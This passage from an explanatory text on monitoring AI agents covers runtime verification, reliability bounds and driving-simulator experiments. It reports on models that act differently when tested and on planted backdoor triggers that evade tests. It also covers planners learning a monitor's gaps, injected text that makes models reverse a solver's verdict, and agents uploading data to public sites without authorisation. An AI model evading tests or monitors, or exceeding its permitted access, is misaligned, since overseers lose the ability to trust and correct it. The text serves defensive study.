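| Faithful | Match | Match | Match |
| Reverses only the conclusion | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Reverses both | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |

The monitor that compares the conclusion with the true verdict catches every reversal and raises no false alarms. The others fail because some wrong answers give them exactly the same inputs as faithful answers would. The monitor that compares the true and restated verdicts misses a reversal of the conclusion alone, since the conclusion is not one of its inputs. The monitor that compares the conclusion with the restated verdict fails when the model reverses both, since a faithful answer would produce the same pair if the true verdict were the opposite.

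Huang and Deng tested five open models on 480 trials in which the material the model read contained planted misleading text. The models reversed the conclusion in 295 trials. In 57% of these reversals the model still restated the verdict correctly, so a monitor that compared only the verdicts would have missed them. The consistency check between conclusion and restated verdict would have missed the other 43%. A prompt that warned the models about untrusted text cut the reversals to 68, but the model still restated the verdict correctly in 53% of those, so the verdict monitor would have missed a similar share.

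The theorem assumes that the solver is correct and that the formula expresses what the user asked. The second assumption is strong. Huang and Deng cite a study in which a capable model produced only 38 perfect translations out of 150. If the formula is wrong, their best monitor will approve a correct answer to a different question, just as the refund monitor approves the right price for the wrong garment. The monitor must also identify the conclusion. In the experiments, the models answered in a fixed two-line format, which is easier to read than ordinary prose.

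They also prove that a sound and complete monitor exists exactly when the system could do without the model's conclusion. To check the conclusion, the monitor has to compute the right one from the verdict, and the system could send that to the user instead. Once the shop has the warehouse scan, for example, it can look up the price of the scanned item and pay that amount, so the agent no longer needs to choose it.

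### Passing every test

So far the hidden fact has been about the world. It can also be about the planner. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers testers who want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it follows the intended rules and aims. An alignment hypothesis, in this framework, specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction, including those that nobody tests. The theorem makes three assumptions:

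1. The testers observe behaviour on only a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested.
3. Two different hypotheses agree on all the tested interactions and disagree on some of the others.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of this kind can show which of the two hypotheses is true. Each tested interaction is equally likely under both hypotheses, so every possible set of test results is too, and repeating the tests does not help distinguish them.

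Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that must get past lava to reach a goal. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails, but in deployment only half the bridges have them. An agent that takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise behaves perfectly in every test.

Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result" and that behavioural tests can still find violations and measure compliance within the range they cover. The theorem rests mainly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Its practical importance depends on whether real planners fit that assumption. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This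 shows that such a model can exist, but not how often training produces one by accident.

The paper also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in and out of tests. Let I be the mutual information between what the model can observe and whether it is being tested, which is a measure of how well its observations give the test away. Let V be the largest difference, between testing and use, in the probability of any set of actions. Then

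V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so an action that the model takes in 1% of test cases can't occur in more than 11% of cases in use. If tests are indistinguishable from real use, I is zero and the model must behave the same in both. This is a reason to make tests closely resemble real requests. But 11% is a poor guarantee for a shop that wants fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000. To limit the difference between tests and use to 0.1 percentage points, the shop would need I to be at most 0.0000005.

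A deployed monitor has one advantage over a tester, which is that it receives the untested interactions as they happen. If the refund agent skips the identity check only with real customers, the automaton for rule 1 still catches the first payment made without it. The theorem limits what the shop can conclude from a long period without alarms. Cryptographers have shown stronger negative results. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no practical outside test would find, and for some models no efficient filter on inputs or outputs can block everything harmful.

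### Lost, reordered and altered events

A trace can also differ from the events that occurred. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four basic disturbances: an event disappears, two neighbouring events swap places, one event turns into another, or an event appears twice. They mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones causes false readings, which forces engineers to tune monitors by hand.

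Each disturbance affects only some rules. The table compares rule 1 with the rule that the agent never pays twice, for monitors that assume the trace is accurate.

| Disturbance | No payment before an identity check | No second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost events | False alarms and missed violations | Missed violations only |
| Events out of order | False alarms and missed violations | No effect on the final verdict |
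| Repeated events | No effect | False alarms only |
| Altered events | False alarms and missed violations | False alarms and missed violations |

Under rule 1, a sound run looks like a violation if its identity check is missing from the trace, and a real violation can go undetected if a payment is missing. If the trace contains two payments, the run broke the rule against second payments, however many other events are missing.

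In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a property immune to a disturbance if the disturbance can't change its verdict. They call a single verdict trustworthy if it is sure to be correct despite the disturbance. When events can only get lost, the alarm about a second payment is trustworthy, but the absence of an alarm is not. Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property immune to one occurrence of a disturbance is immune to any number, because each further occurrence acts on a trace that could have come from a run and so again leaves the verdict unchanged. Designers therefore need to check only the effect of a single swap or loss.

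A monitor can also allow for gaps. If the shop numbers its events and number 7 arrives after number 5, the monitor can keep its verdict at "not yet known" until number 6 arrives. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a three-valued logic for reasoning correctly when messages are late or lost, and its prototype handled hundreds of out-of-order events per second. But if the monitor holds a payment until the missing event arrives, the customer has to wait, and if the event never arrives, the shop needs another rule for what to do. The model in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* avoids part of this difficulty by assuming a central layer that preserves the order in which events are delivered, which a shop can't take for granted if its warehouse and payment systems keep separate clocks.

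Unreliable sensors can also undo diagnosability. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends the definition to systems in which one run can produce several different traces. A fault is then diagnosable only if, after some finite delay, a faulty run cannot produce any trace that a sound run could also produce. Suppose the warehouse scanner occasionally fails to register a parcel. If the agent mistakes a jacket for a coat and the scan fails, the trace is the same as for a real coat whose scan failed, so the fault is no longer diagnosable even if the scanner works 999 times in 1,000. The shop can restore protection by requiring a scan before any payment, though this delays some sound refunds. Engineers have used similar rules in robots and vehicles, requiring the planner to supply evidence before it acts.

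### What partial knowledge of the inside recovers

The discussion so far has treated the planner's internals as unknown. Bollig distinguishes black-box systems, which people can only observe; white-box systems, for which they have an accurate model; and grey-box systems, whose models leave some things out or allow more behaviour than the real systems have.

Partial knowledge of the system helps because it rules out continuations. Let S be a set of runs that includes every run the system can produce. After a trace u, a grey-box monitor reaches its verdict as before, but considers only continuations w with uw ∈ S. When all continuations counted, the monitor could not reach a verdict on any finite trace for Rule 2, that every request eventually gets a reply. But suppose the shop's software shuts the agent down after 100 tool calls, and nothing can send a reply after that. If a request is still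 open at the shutdown, no continuation in S contains a reply to it, and the monitor can report a violation.

This kind of knowledge concerns the ordinary software around the planner, so the shop can have it without understanding the language model. But it has to be correct, because if S leaves out a run that can happen, such as one where a second program sends replies after the shutdown, the monitor may report a violation that never took place. Including runs that can't happen only makes the monitor output "not yet known" more often than necessary.

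Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) show in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* that some rules about sets of runs cannot be checked by observing runs alone. One such rule requires that for every run there is a different run in which a certain event happens at the same steps. A black-box monitor can neither confirm nor refute this rule, because a run with no match so far may or may not have one among the runs the monitor hasn't seen. Stucki and colleagues built a monitor for a rule of a related form, data minimisation by a program that collects data from several sources. The monitor passes evidence from runs to an analyser that examines the program's code. Its verdicts are sound, but it returns none where the analysis is too imprecise. Nobody has a comparable analyser for a planner whose code is a language model's billions of parameters.

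Reading the planner's internal state could in principle distinguish two planners that behave identically in every test. Santos-Grueiro mentions interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, as a possible route. But it is still an open problem to establish that a particular internal feature corresponds to dependable good behaviour rather than good behaviour that appears only in tests.

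### Failures by where the evidence is

Some serious failures are obvious from the action record, if it covers the right actions. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a rule-based tool for observing agents' file activity, commands and network connections, cites two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, just to get a web address it could cite. In the other, agents told to use only local files passed a spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service because a fault kept them from reading each other's files. A rule against uploads to outside hosts would cover both cases, but a monitor that received only the agents' final answers could not apply it.

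Other failures leave the action record looking normal. An agent might refuse a doubtful claim because of the customer's surname but give a permitted reason, so that only its internal processing differs from a sound run. If an agent has a planted trigger, even inspecting its internals may reveal nothing until someone uses the trigger. The table sorts these cases by where the evidence is in a single run. A failure can move up the table when engineers add a sensor or join two logs, as the mistaken jacket does once the trace includes the scan.

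| Where the evidence is | Examples | What detection requires |
|---|---|---|
| In the action record | The agent pays before an identity check, or uploads private data to a public website. | A rule, and a trace that covers every way of doing the forbidden thing |
| Only in an outside reference | The agent refunds the price of the wrong garment, or a model reverses a solver's verdict. | A trusted source that doesn't pass through the planner, such as a warehouse scan or the solver's own output |
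| Only inside the planner | The agent refuses a claim because of the customer's surname and gives a permitted reason. | Access to the planner's internal state and a dependable way to interpret it |
| Nowhere until harm occurs | A planted phrase makes the agent accept a false claim, and the first sign is the loss. | Nothing detects it beforehand; a cap on each payment can limit the damage |

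## Probability: random planners, false alarms and system reliability

Rule 4 of the refund agent says that fewer than 1 refund in 1,000 is wrong. Unlike the other rules, it limits how often something happens. Let p be the probability that the agent gets a randomly chosen refund wrong. Rule 4 requires p < 0.001. An agent with p = 0.0005 keeps the rule and an agent with p = 0.005 breaks it, but both usually pay the right amount and sometimes pay the wrong one. The shop can't tell from a single run which agent it has, so no single run can break rule 4. A wrong refund breaks rule 3, but it is only weak evidence about whether the agent keeps rule 4.

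The two agents might be capable of exactly the same runs and differ only in how often they produce each one. Rule 4 is therefore a requirement on a probability distribution over runs, and a monitor can only estimate whether the agent meets it. To avoid statistics, the shop could require that no batch of 1,000 refunds contain an error. This is a safety property, and a monitor could check it with a counter. But the agent with p = 0.0005 would make at least one error in 39% of batches, so the monitor would keep raising alarms about an agent that satisfies the original rule.

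### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop checks n refunds and finds no errors. If p were 0.001, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999ⁿ, and if p were higher, the chance would be lower still. For 95% confidence, the shop needs this chance to be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

The shop therefore needs 2,995 independent refunds without an error. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of keeping rule 4.

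Many good agents would also fail the test. An agent that errs once in 2,000 refunds, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 28,000. The shop can instead use a longer test that allows for some errors, for example one error in a run of about 4,740 refunds, but it has to choose the test beforehand. If it extends the test whenever an error turns up, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

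For small error rates, the number of clean runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the target rate. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider that about the lowest rate random testing can feasibly support. The combined safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor have a far lower claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand (an occasion on which the system has to act), according to *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017). Testing that claim directly would take about 3 billion clean demands.

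The calculation also depends on how the shop tests. Littlewood and Rushby call a test statistically valid only if each case comes up with the same probability as in real use and the check on each answer is sound. If the shop's check misses half of all wrong refunds, 2,995 refunds that pass it support only the claim that at most 1 refund in 500 is wrong. The cases also need to be independent, because the shop would learn little about how the agent handles coats from 2,995 refunds for the same jacket.

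### Why retraining restarts the count

The 2,995 refunds are evidence only about the agent that made them. If the supplier retrains it, the new agent has its own error probability, which the formula doesn't relate to the old one, so the shop has to start gathering evidence again from zero.

The old record would still be partly useful if the two agents were known to be very similar. If they treat at most a share δ of requests differently, the new error rate exceeds the old one by at most δ. But δ would have to be well below 1 in 1,000 to help with rule 4, and showing that would take thousands of new runs. A shop that makes 100 refunds a day needs 30 days to collect 2,995 of them, so it will never finish if its supplier updates the model every two weeks.

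A change in the customers has the same effect, since p depends on which requests arrive as well as on how the agent handles them. The automaton for rule 1 doesn't have this problem because its guarantee covers every possible sequence of events, so the shop doesn't need to know how often each sequence occurs.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

Because the supplier may not announce a change, the shop may want a monitor that detects one. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this with a single stored number. Let f₀(x) be the probability of an observation x before the change, and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The monitor computes

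S₀ = 0, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]),

and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Observations that are more likely after the change push the sum up, and the others pull it down. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long period of good behaviour doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Each wrong refund adds ln 5, or about 1.61, and each correct one subtracts about 0.004. With h = 9.21, six wrong refunds set off the alarm if at most 111 correct ones come between the first and the last.

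A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If the observations are independent and f₀ is right, the average number of refunds before a false alarm is at least eʰ. After a change, the average delay is roughly h/D, where D is the average amount each observation then adds to the sum (about 0.0041 here).

| Threshold h | Average refunds before a false alarm | Approximate refunds before detecting the change |
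|---|---|---|
| 6.91 | At least 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 9.21 | At least 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 11.51 | At least 100,000 | 2,800 |

The trade-off is favourable, because making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 570 more refunds. But the delay is already long, since errors are rare even after the change. At the middle threshold, the agent will have made about 11 wrong refunds by the time the alarm goes off. No threshold eliminates false alarms, because a sound agent will eventually produce, by chance, a cluster of errors large enough to trigger one.

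The shop can detect change faster by watching something more common than errors. If the agent normally approves half of all requests, a monitor with the same threshold would detect a rise to 60% after about 460 requests. But approvals may have risen because the shop sold a batch of faulty jackets. The monitor is then an anomaly detector, and somebody has to check whether the change is a failure.

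### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, a monitor with an apparently low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the agent fails in 1 run of 1,000, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs there will be about

- 100 failures, of which the monitor detects 90, and
- 99,900 sound runs, of which it flags 999.

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. In general, if failures occur in a share b of runs, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, the share of alarms that are real is

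bd / (bd + (1 − b)a).

Detecting more failures would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 9% even if the monitor detected every failure. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09%. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether a study measures it per run or per check. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 20 independent checks flags 18% of sound runs.

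Whether an 8% share of correct alarms is acceptable depends on how the shop uses the alarms. If an employee reviews each one, the shop finds 90% of its failures by reading about 1% of its runs, which is well worth the effort. If the monitor blocks payments automatically, it stops 11 sound refunds for every wrong one. The shop then gains only if paying a wrong refund costs it more than 11 times as much as blocking a sound one.

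If the trace is accurate, the automaton for rule 1 raises no false alarms about rule 1, so its alarms stay trustworthy even when violations are rare. Rarity does make alarms less trustworthy when they come from anomaly detectors, language models acting as judges, or rules that only roughly match what people object to.

### Whether determinism costs the monitor anything

A monitor can behave randomly, as the planner does. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2008) studies random monitors with finitely many states. After each event, such a monitor picks its next state at random, with fixed probabilities, and once it enters the alarm state it never leaves. What it can achieve depends on which errors the designer will tolerate.

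| Requirement on the monitor | Rules it can handle |
|---|---|
| A sound run never raises an alarm, and a violation has some chance of raising one | Exactly those that a deterministic finite-state monitor can handle |
| The chance of an alarm is always above or below some cut-off by a fixed margin | The same |
| A violation raises an alarm with probability 1, and a sound run has some chance of raising none | More, including some that are not safety properties |
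| The chance of an alarm is above a cut-off for violations and at or below it for sound runs, with no margin | More, including some safety properties that no finite-state deterministic monitor can handle |

The proof for monitors without false alarms uses the powerset construction. The resulting deterministic monitor raises an alarm as soon as the coin-tossing monitor could be in its alarm state, so it always detects violations that the coin-tossing monitor would detect only with some probability. Randomness therefore adds no detection power if the monitor must never raise a false alarm.

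The extra power in the last two rows is hard to use. One example is the rule that the agent replies at least once. A deterministic monitor can never raise an alarm on this rule, because a reply might still come. A randomised monitor can toss a coin after each event before the first reply and raise an alarm on heads. If the agent never replies, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm with probability 1. But if the agent first replies at the 11th event, the monitor has already tossed the coin ten times, and there is a 99.9% chance that it has raised a false alarm. Where there is no margin around the cut-off, a sound run and a violation can have almost the same chance of an alarm, so a single alarm is almost no help in telling which occurred.

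Even with this extra power, randomised monitors can't handle rule 2, that every request eventually gets a reply. Chadha and colleagues prove that every rule they can handle is a countable union of safety properties, and rule 2 is not such a union. They also show that randomised monitors are harder to check. If the monitor may err in both directions, no algorithm can decide in general whether it would let even one run pass. For a deterministic finite-state monitor, a simple search of its states is enough to decide this.

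Randomness matters much more in interactive proofs, where a verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier must work in polynomial time, which means its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the verifier is deterministic, the prover can predict every question and could send all the answers at once. The verifier can then confirm only the answers to problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier can toss coins and accepts a tiny chance of error, it can confirm answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that computers can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Adi Shamir proved this in 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved that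 it is larger at all.

A familiar puzzle shows why tossing coins helps a checker. A colour-blind person holds two balls, and a friend claims that they have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If the swaps followed a schedule the friend knew, the friend could answer correctly every time even if the balls were identical.

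Little of this applies to an ordinary monitor, which doesn't query the planner and checks every event against a simple rule. It becomes relevant if the shop can check only 1 refund in 100 and somebody might exploit the gaps. Checking every hundredth refund would be predictable, so the shop should choose at random. The monitor can still be deterministic in the sense used here if it uses a stored secret random key to select the refunds. Outsiders then can't predict the selection, but investigators with the key can replay it exactly.

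### Why measured failure rates do not multiply

Suppose the planner makes a serious error on 1 demand in 1,000, and tests suggest that the monitor would miss an error on 1 demand in 1,000. Both may fail together on more than 1 demand in a million, because the same demands may be hard for both. Multiplying the two rates to get 1 in a million assumes that the failures are independent.

For example, suppose that 1% of requests are hard, perhaps because several orders arrived in one parcel. Assume that the planner and the monitor each fail on 10% of the hard requests, independently of each other, and never on the rest. Each then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all requests. Multiplying these two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000. The actual joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher.

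The general formula uses a difficulty function for each component. For a demand x, θ_A(x) is the probability that a program developed in the same way as component A fails on x, and θ_B(x) is the same for component B. The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen demand is

P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where P_A and P_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive when the demands that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.000099, or 99% of the total.

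Experiments support this concern. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, cite several in which programs written by separate teams tended to fail together more often than independence would predict. The covariance can also be negative if the developers use methods with different weaknesses, but they would find it hard to confirm this. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe engineers who were licensing a protection system and needed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one part and 10⁻² for the other, which they considered very pessimistic, and hoped the pessimism would make up for any dependence.

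In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, each part of a system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and an assessor is 90% confident that the parts together are at least as reliable as independent parts would be. The assessor's cautious estimate of the system's probability of failure per demand is then about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the estimate falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still some 20 times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the parts' failure probabilities.

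The shop can avoid the problem by measuring how often the monitor misses the planner's own errors. In the example with hard requests, that share is 10%, and 0.001 × 0.1 gives the correct answer of 1 in 10,000. But this requires a good sample of the planner's real errors, which are rare, and errors that testers plant may be easier to spot. The share can also change when the planner changes, as in one driving simulation where coverage fell.

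### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. It was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down, and the assessors could reasonably hope that it had no design faults.

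Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask how likely the simple component is to be imperfect, instead of how often it fails. Here the complex component is the planner and the simple one is the monitor, which can put the system into a safe state. Let p_A be the probability that the planner fails on a randomly chosen demand. The monitor is perfect if it would not fail on any demand, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. There are four cases, depending on whether the planner fails and whether the monitor is perfect.

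| | Monitor perfect | Monitor imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Planner succeeds | The system does not fail | The system does not fail |
| Planner fails | The monitor makes the system safe | Assume that the system fails |

The table leaves false alarms aside. The system can fail only when the planner fails and the monitor is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(planner fails and monitor is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

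The last step requires the monitor's being imperfect and the planner's failing on a given demand to be independent events. Whether the monitor program is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so knowing this doesn't help predict whether the planner will fail on a particular one. Zhao and colleagues compare this to drawing one ball from an urn of demands and another from an urn of programs the developers might have written. Hard demands no longer matter, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every planner failure.

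The independence assumption could be wrong if developers trained the planner with the monitor in place and rewarded the planner for getting past it. The planner could then learn the gaps in an imperfect monitor, which would make it fail more often. In that case, p_A in the formula has to be the planner's failure rate given an imperfect monitor, which may be much higher than its overall rate.

The bound is also an average over the monitors that the developers might have produced. If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the product is 10⁻⁵, but the failure rate varies between shops. In about 99 shops out of 100, the monitor is perfect and the system never fails in this way. In the remaining shop, the system may fail as often as 1 demand in 1,000, and the shop would have no way of knowing this in advance.

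### Shared faults and false alarms

In practice, people have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be linked. If an assessor finds that the planner's developers misunderstood a requirement, he may suspect that the monitor's developers did too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a term C, the assessor's probability that some fault affects both components. They assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

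C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates, assuming that there is no shared fault.

They suggest cautious values for a well-designed system: C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻². The result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from shared faults, so even a monitor that was certain to be perfect would only halve the figure. A shop would need a good reason to use this value of C, because its agent and monitor may depend on the same log, order database and understanding of the refund policy.

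If the shop retrains the agent, it has to estimate P_A again, but its earlier evidence about P_B still holds, which is a practical advantage of a simple monitor. A language model acting as judge is too complex for anyone to claim credibly that it is perfect, so the covariance formula applies to its failures. If the judge and the agent are related models, the same requests may well be hard for both.

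The same reasoning applies to false alarms. For a system in which a planner runs continuously and a monitor raises alarms, Littlewood and Rushby bound the risk per unit of time by

c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2).

The terms with subscript 1 cover missed failures, and those with subscript 2 cover false alarms. c₁ and c₂ are the losses from each kind of error, and M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which shared parts, such as sensors, cause each kind. F_A is the planner's failure rate. P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and P_B2 is the probability that it is imperfect at avoiding false alarms. F_B2 is the rate at which it raises false alarms if it is imperfect at avoiding them.

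A fairly modest claim about missed failures, such as P_B1 = 10⁻³, greatly reduces the risk because this probability multiplies an already low failure rate. Only the monitor can cause false alarms. If they have serious consequences and the shop has no evidence about F_B2, it may need a much stronger claim, such as P_B2 = 10⁻⁶. Testing can ease this requirement by showing that F_B2 is small.

Attempts to prevent false alarms can make a monitor useless. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level and would have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them counted as healthy even though it couldn't send commands to the pumps. The investigators didn't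 explain this arrangement, but Littlewood and Rushby think it was probably meant to avoid false alarms.

### Later refinements

The probability that the monitor is imperfect is the least well supported number in the bound, because experience provides little evidence about it. A long clean record may mean that the monitor is perfect, or only that it fails very rarely. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of clean tests would not increase confidence in perfection.

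They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability of at most some tiny number ε. If p_B is now the probability that the monitor is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The developers can choose ε to suit the system's expected life. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of surviving all 100 if ε is about 10⁻⁴.

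Clean tests increase confidence that the monitor is quasi-perfect, but slowly. In one illustration with ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the probability that it is not quasi-perfect falls from 78% to 74% after 100,000 clean demands, and to about 0.01% after 10 million.

Zhao and colleagues also show that the bound on the system's failure probability depends heavily on an assessor's remaining doubts. Suppose she is 95% confident that the planner fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1%, and ε is 10⁻⁷. If she says nothing about the other 5%, the bound is about 5%, because both components might be hopeless. If she can rule out the very bad cases, and is certain that the planner's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and that p_B is at most 10%, the bound drops to about 5 in a million.

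Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, warns that cautious assumptions can lead to absurd conclusions when people learn from experience. The original bound is based on the assumption that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the planner. An assessor who takes this literally must conclude, as soon as the monitor catches one failure, that the monitor is perfect and the system will never fail. The assumption is safe only for calculating a bound before observing the system. Popov also finds that estimates can be too optimistic if they are based only on failures of the whole system and not on those of its parts. The shop should therefore log the errors that its monitor catches as well as those that reach customers.

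### Perfect at what?

In these formulas, a perfect monitor is one that always meets its requirement, but the requirement itself may be poor. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did not fail, because it did what its designers had required.

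They considered extending "perfect" to cover the requirement as well, but rejected the idea. A requirement such as a limit on roll rate is a model of the outside world, and how well it fits varies from one demand to the next. It therefore has a failure rate of its own and doesn't belong in p_B.

For the shop, this can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the agent fails on 1 request in 1,000 and, as in the earlier example, only 60% of its failures break a written rule, so that even a perfect monitor misses the other 40%. With p_B = 10⁻² and no shared faults, the bound on the system's failure rate is

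0.0004 + 0.0006 × 0.01 = 0.000406,

or about 4 in 10,000, which is 40 times the 10⁻⁵ that the simple product would suggest. A better monitor could remove only the last 0.000006. To get below 4 in 10,000, the shop would have to write better rules or find an agent that fails less often.

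## Experiments with driving systems and robots

Researchers have to run a planner and its monitor together to find out how often both fail at once, because they can't calculate this from the separate failure rates. Driving simulators make such tests practical, since simulated crashes do no damage and researchers can repeat a journey exactly.

### A safer driver in a less safe car

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether a monitor keeps its coverage when the planner improves. The planner was a neural network, saved at five stages of training, that drove a simulated car directly from sensor data. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was an ordinary program that used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to track objects ahead and estimate how fast the car was approaching them. If the car came too close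 for its speed, the monitor applied the emergency brake.

Each of the five drivers attempted 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lowest traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The researchers ran every scenario twice. The driver first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the simulator recorded its actions. The researchers then replayed those actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They counted earlier alarms as false and did not let them trigger braking, because slowing the car early might have kept it from meeting the hazard that had caused the crash. Coverage is the share of the driver's crashes that the monitor averted on replay.

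With twice as many vehicles, the drivers from the second and fifth stages compare as follows.

| | Second stage | Fifth stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.69 | 0.51 | 26% fewer |
| Coverage of the monitor | 0.75 | 0.60 | Down by 0.15 |
| Crashes per km, with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 | 18% more |

Between these two stages, training made the driver safer on its own but made the monitored car more dangerous. This happened at all four traffic levels, although the effect was only 4% at the lowest. The monitor still helped every driver, and over the whole of training the monitored car's crash rate fell from 0.278 per kilometre at the first stage to 0.204 at the fifth.

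Terrosi and colleagues explain the fall in coverage by a change in the mix of hazards. As the driver learned to avoid the hazards that the monitor handled well, a larger share of those that remained were too hard for the monitor. An invented example with two kinds of hazard gives almost the same percentages as the experiment.

| Hazard | Share averted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
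| Slow vehicle ahead | 90% | 80 hazards, 8 crashes | 45 hazards, 4.5 crashes |
| Vehicle crossing from the side | 10% | 20 hazards, 18 crashes | 29 hazards, 26.1 crashes |
| Total | | 100 hazards, 26 crashes | 74 hazards, 30.6 crashes |

Here, coverage falls from 74% to 59% and crashes rise by 18%. Crashes rise only because the driver now creates more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly. If training had reduced both these hazards and the ones the monitor handles well, coverage might still have fallen, but the monitored car would have crashed less often. So a fall in coverage does not by itself prove that a system has become more dangerous.

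Retraining the driver changes the monitor's coverage, which makes crash predictions unreliable. An engineer who measured coverage with the second-stage driver and assumed it would stay the same would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth-stage driver with the monitor, averaged over the traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system whenever they retrain the driver, which is much more work than testing the two components separately.

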